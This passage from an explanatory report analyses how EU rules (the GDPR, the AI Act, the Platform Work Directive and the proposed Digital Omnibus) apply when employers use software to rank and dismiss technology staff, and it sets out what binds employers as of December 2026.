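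These rights cover self-employed drivers and couriers as well as employees. The directive also presumes that people are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a 2020 Bologna ruling against Deliveroo, whose system had cut riders' access to shifts if they missed work, even because of illness or a strike. An office ranking that counts sick leave as low output similarly penalises illness, but the directive does not apply to it.

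The EU's Platform Work Directive applies to digital labour platforms, which it defines as companies that provide a service at least partly online, at a customer's request, and organise paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service. The company must also use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Meta runs an online service and monitors its staff, but its users do not ask it to send them a worker. Uber is a platform for its drivers, but almost certainly not for the engineers who write its app, because nobody orders their work through it. If Uber closed the accounts of a driver and an engineer, the directive would almost certainly help only the driver. A technology company that pays freelancers through its own website to label images for customers would probably be a platform for those freelancers and an ordinary employer for everyone else.

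Even drivers and couriers have had little benefit so far. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as the only ones that had done so. Haász (2026), a Hungarian journalist citing EUobserver, added Lithuania on 4 December. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Ireland and the Netherlands are not among the four that finished on time.

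The delay matters because a directive cannot impose duties on a private company until a state has written it into national law. A driver in Paris therefore cannot sue Uber under the directive, although French judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, but it does so slowly. Simet and Bacciarelli mention a €34 million fine it imposed on Germany over the whistleblower directive, more than three years after the deadline.

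Simet and Bacciarelli also cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. Texas has no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR, so the figures may be lower in Europe, but they are a good argument for requiring a person to review the case before the account is closed.

Some national laws on workplace software already cover every employer. Since 2021, Spanish companies have had to tell their works councils about the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions or decisions on who keeps a job. This rule is more useful to an engineer in Madrid than the directive, provided her workplace has elected representatives. Italian employers must inform staff about fully automated systems used to manage or dismiss them.

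### What the AI Act will require

The AI Act is a regulation, so it needs no national law to bind employers. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate their performance. It applies whether or not the company is a platform, and it covers a parent company outside the EU that uses the system's output in the EU, for example to dismiss staff in Dublin.

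Software that ranks staff for layoffs would remain high-risk under the AI Act even if, as employers usually argue, a manager made the final decision. The Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if they profile people, as a program that evaluates each engineer's performance does. Article 22 of the GDPR is narrower on this point because it stops applying once a person has genuinely made the decision.

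In another respect the AI Act covers less, because it defines AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. A program that learned from past appraisals which engineers were likely to do well would meet this definition. A spreadsheet that counts code changes, like the one that ranked Lena last in Munich, probably would not, because it only follows fixed rules that a person wrote. An employer could therefore avoid the Act by using cruder software, which would not necessarily be fairer.

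An employer that uses a high-risk system will have to:

- put people in charge of overseeing it who have the competence, training and authority to do so;
- make sure that the data it feeds into the system are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months;
- inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using the system at work;
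- tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

The duty of oversight resembles the test regulators already apply to human reviewers under the GDPR, but it does not specify how long an overseer must spend on each case. The vice-president who approved 200 names in an hour had enough authority, and a training course might give her enough competence. The duty to inform is weaker than a German works council's right of consent. Logs kept for six months would outlast the deadline for suing over a dismissal in most countries, though not in France or Italy.

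Many technology companies would build such a tool themselves, so they would also have the duties of a provider. These include testing the data for bias, documenting how the system works, designing it so that people can oversee it, and registering it in an EU database. Companies that breach the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Article 86 of the Act could matter most to a dismissed engineer. If an employer bases a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a high-risk system's output, the person affected can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, even if the decision was not solely automated. This would close the gap that Metikoš criticised in the Amsterdam rulings.

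### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed to postpone them. The new date for systems used in employment is 2 December 2027 (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission's reason for the delay is that technical standards and other support should be ready before companies have to comply. The amendment has been in force since July (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

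Employers probably have the stronger argument, which is that Article 86 does not apply yet because no workplace system legally counts as high-risk until the rules that classify it take effect. An employee could argue that it already applies because it is not in the chapter on high-risk systems.

The delay could last longer than 16 months for some staff. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were already in use before the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that installed a ranking program in early 2027 could use it in a 2028 layoff without the Act requiring it to inform anyone. Companies update software often, so many would eventually lose this exemption, but they and their staff will probably disagree about which updates are significant.

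### Emotion recognition

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. An employer that used AI to score engineers' enthusiasm from their faces on video calls would break this rule, whether or not the scores were used in a layoff.

The ban covers only systems that work from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm. The Commission's guidelines exclude tools that infer mood from the content of written messages, so the ban would probably not have caught the plug-in that the Italian data-protection regulator warned about. The Platform Work Directive is not limited to biometric data. Haász reports that it forbids platforms to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state. Platform workers such as couriers therefore have more protection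 from mood analysis than the engineers who program their apps, although the engineers can still rely on the GDPR.

The ban would cover the keystroke monitoring alleged against Meta in California only if the employees showed that Meta used it to infer emotions. They allege that the monitoring measured productivity, and intrusiveness alone would not bring it under the ban.

### The Commission's plans for the GDPR

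On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. According to Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, the Commission estimates that the package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but did not carry out a full impact assessment.

Article 22 now gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions for contract, legal authority and consent. The Commission would turn the article into a list of cases in which a company may make such decisions. The three cases would stay the same, but the contract exception would become easier to use. An employee can now argue that automation was unnecessary because people could have done the job just as well. Under the proposal, automation could count as necessary even if a person could have made the decision. An employer would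 still struggle to bring a dismissal within the contract exception.

The Commission would also let a company refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The company would need only reasonable grounds to believe the request was excessive. An engineer who asks for her ranking because she is suing over her dismissal could easily fall under this exception. The rule that she need not give a reason would then be much less useful to her.

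Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed changes to four past cases. They argue that in the case of the deactivated drivers, Uber could have defended automatic fraud detection as necessary for its contracts. This defence would have strengthened Uber's position, but the company might still have lost, because the exception's safeguards would have applied and Uber could not show that it had heard the three drivers who won. The study is more persuasive on access requests, because the drivers would have had much less evidence without them.

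A report from the German political foundation FES also describes access requests as a substitute for court-ordered disclosure, which many countries lack. The first platform worker whom an Italian court recognised as an employee had obtained evidence this way. If employers could refuse requests more easily, even an unlawful refusal would often keep dismissed workers from getting their data in time to sue, because regulators and courts are unlikely to overturn it before the short German and Spanish deadlines for challenging a dismissal.

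### What the governments changed

The member states' governments have softened the proposal, as a draft that the Council circulated on 22 June shows (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

| | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of Article 22 | A right not to be subject to solely automated decisions | A list of permitted cases | A right again |
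| If a person could have made the decision | Automation may be unnecessary | Automation can still be necessary | Automation can still be necessary, according to the explanatory introduction |
| Grounds for refusing an access request | Manifestly unfounded or excessive | Also abuse for purposes other than data protection | Also an abusive intention that the company can demonstrate |

In March, the digital-rights network EDRi welcomed the return to the old structure of Article 22 in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). This concession is smaller than it looks, because the Commission's main change remains in the explanatory introduction. The introduction does not bind courts as the articles do, but judges use it to interpret them. An employer could therefore quote it whenever an employee argued that a manager should have made the decision.

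On access requests, the Council draft stays close to the Court of Justice's *Brillen Rottler* ruling, which requires the company to prove abuse. Some governments wanted reasonable grounds for suspicion to be enough. Cyprus, which then chaired the talks, objected in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) that this would affect people's rights and did not match the court's recent case law. The draft also treats a request as abusive if the person makes it "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure". Employers would probably try to apply this wording to people collecting evidence for a lawsuit, although that is not the same as disrupting one.

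Under the draft, companies would no longer have to tell people how their data is used in some simple situations, such as a craftsman dealing with clients. The explanatory introduction excludes employment from this exemption, so employers would still have to tell staff.

The governments did not adopt the June draft. According to *Digital Omnibus*, a page by the Czech industry association AAVIT, a group of states led by Germany asked for more time. A second attempt failed on 7 October. The member states' ambassadors agreed on a 179-page text, document 14756/26, on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The June wording on Articles 12 and 22 is therefore only a guide to the Council's final position, because the governments negotiated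 for four more months and restored an article on AI that the June draft had left out.

Under that article, companies may rely on their legitimate interests when they use personal data to develop or operate AI. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* that this would make nearly any use of data for AI automatically lawful. That is probably too strong. Cornelißen's description links the new article to the existing rule, which implies that companies must still weigh their legitimate interests against the interests of the people concerned. An employer that ranked its engineers with an AI tool would still gain a useful argument that its use of their data was lawful. But the article would not let the tool alone choose whom to dismiss, since legitimate interests are not among the exceptions in Article 22.

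Industry groups think the Council has removed too much. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), an article on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, criticises a reform that "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" (the explanatory introduction). The treatment of Article 22 fits that description well. Employees have reason to dislike it too, because they would not know how much weight a court would give the recitals until someone sued.

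The law will not change until Parliament and the Council agree on a final text, and Parliament has no position yet. MEPs have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo. A joint draft from the civil liberties and industry committees largely keeps the safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions that an earlier draft proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. The current Articles 15 and 22 therefore apply in full to a layoff this winter.

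### A law for every employer?

On 17 December 2025, Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management that would extend much of the protection platform workers have to all workplaces. Employers would have to tell staff in writing which systems they use and consult staff representatives. A person would have to make any decision on hiring, dismissal, pay or discipline, and workers could ask for an explanation and a review. Employers could not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations. The Commission does not have to do what Parliament asks, but it must give reasons if it refuses.

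The main argument for such a law is that protection now depends on facts that have little to do with the harm. Under the directive, an Uber driver will have a right to a human decision and written reasons, but an Uber engineer will not. The AI Act will help the engineer only if the software counts as AI. Many workers are in a similar position. In a 2024 survey cited by FES, 42.3% of workers in the EU said algorithmic management influenced their work. That figure includes mild forms such as automatic shift planning, so it does not show how many people software could select for layoff.

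Employers' federations are right that a new law would overlap with existing law, especially in Germany, where a company with a works council would gain few new duties. But their objection relies on rules that do not yet apply or may soon be weaker. The AI Act's duties for employers are a year away, and the omnibus, which BDA supports, would loosen the GDPR's limits on automated decisions. The federations have a stronger argument that a broad law would also cover harmless tools. Parliament could address this by limiting the strictest duties to decisions on dismissal, discipline and pay.

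The European Commission accepts in *Future of Work in Europe* that algorithmic management must be transparent and under human oversight. Its planned Quality Jobs Act would deal with workplace software, but no proposal was known as of 5 December. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for national laws implementing it came five years later. At that pace, a directive proposed this month would reach technology staff at the end of 2031.

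### What binds a large technology employer today

The table covers a salaried engineer in the EU in December 2026.

| Rule | Does it bind her employer now? | What it requires | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | A person must genuinely decide who is dismissed, with narrow exceptions | The omnibus may widen the contract exception |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes | A copy of her data, normally within a month | The omnibus may make refusals easier |
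| AI Act, emotion recognition | Yes, since February 2025 | No AI that infers her emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons | No change to the date |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Competent oversight, information for staff, logs | Applies from 2 December 2027, with an exemption for many older systems |
| Platform Work Directive | No, only towards people who work through its platform, and only where national law is in place | Human decision, written reasons, review | More countries should adopt laws in 2027 |
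| National rules on workplace software | Yes, in some countries | In Germany, the works council's agreement to monitoring software; in Spain, information for the works council about algorithms | The AI Act allows countries to keep or adopt rules that favour workers |
| Quality Jobs Act | No | Not yet proposed | Would need agreement by Parliament and the Council |
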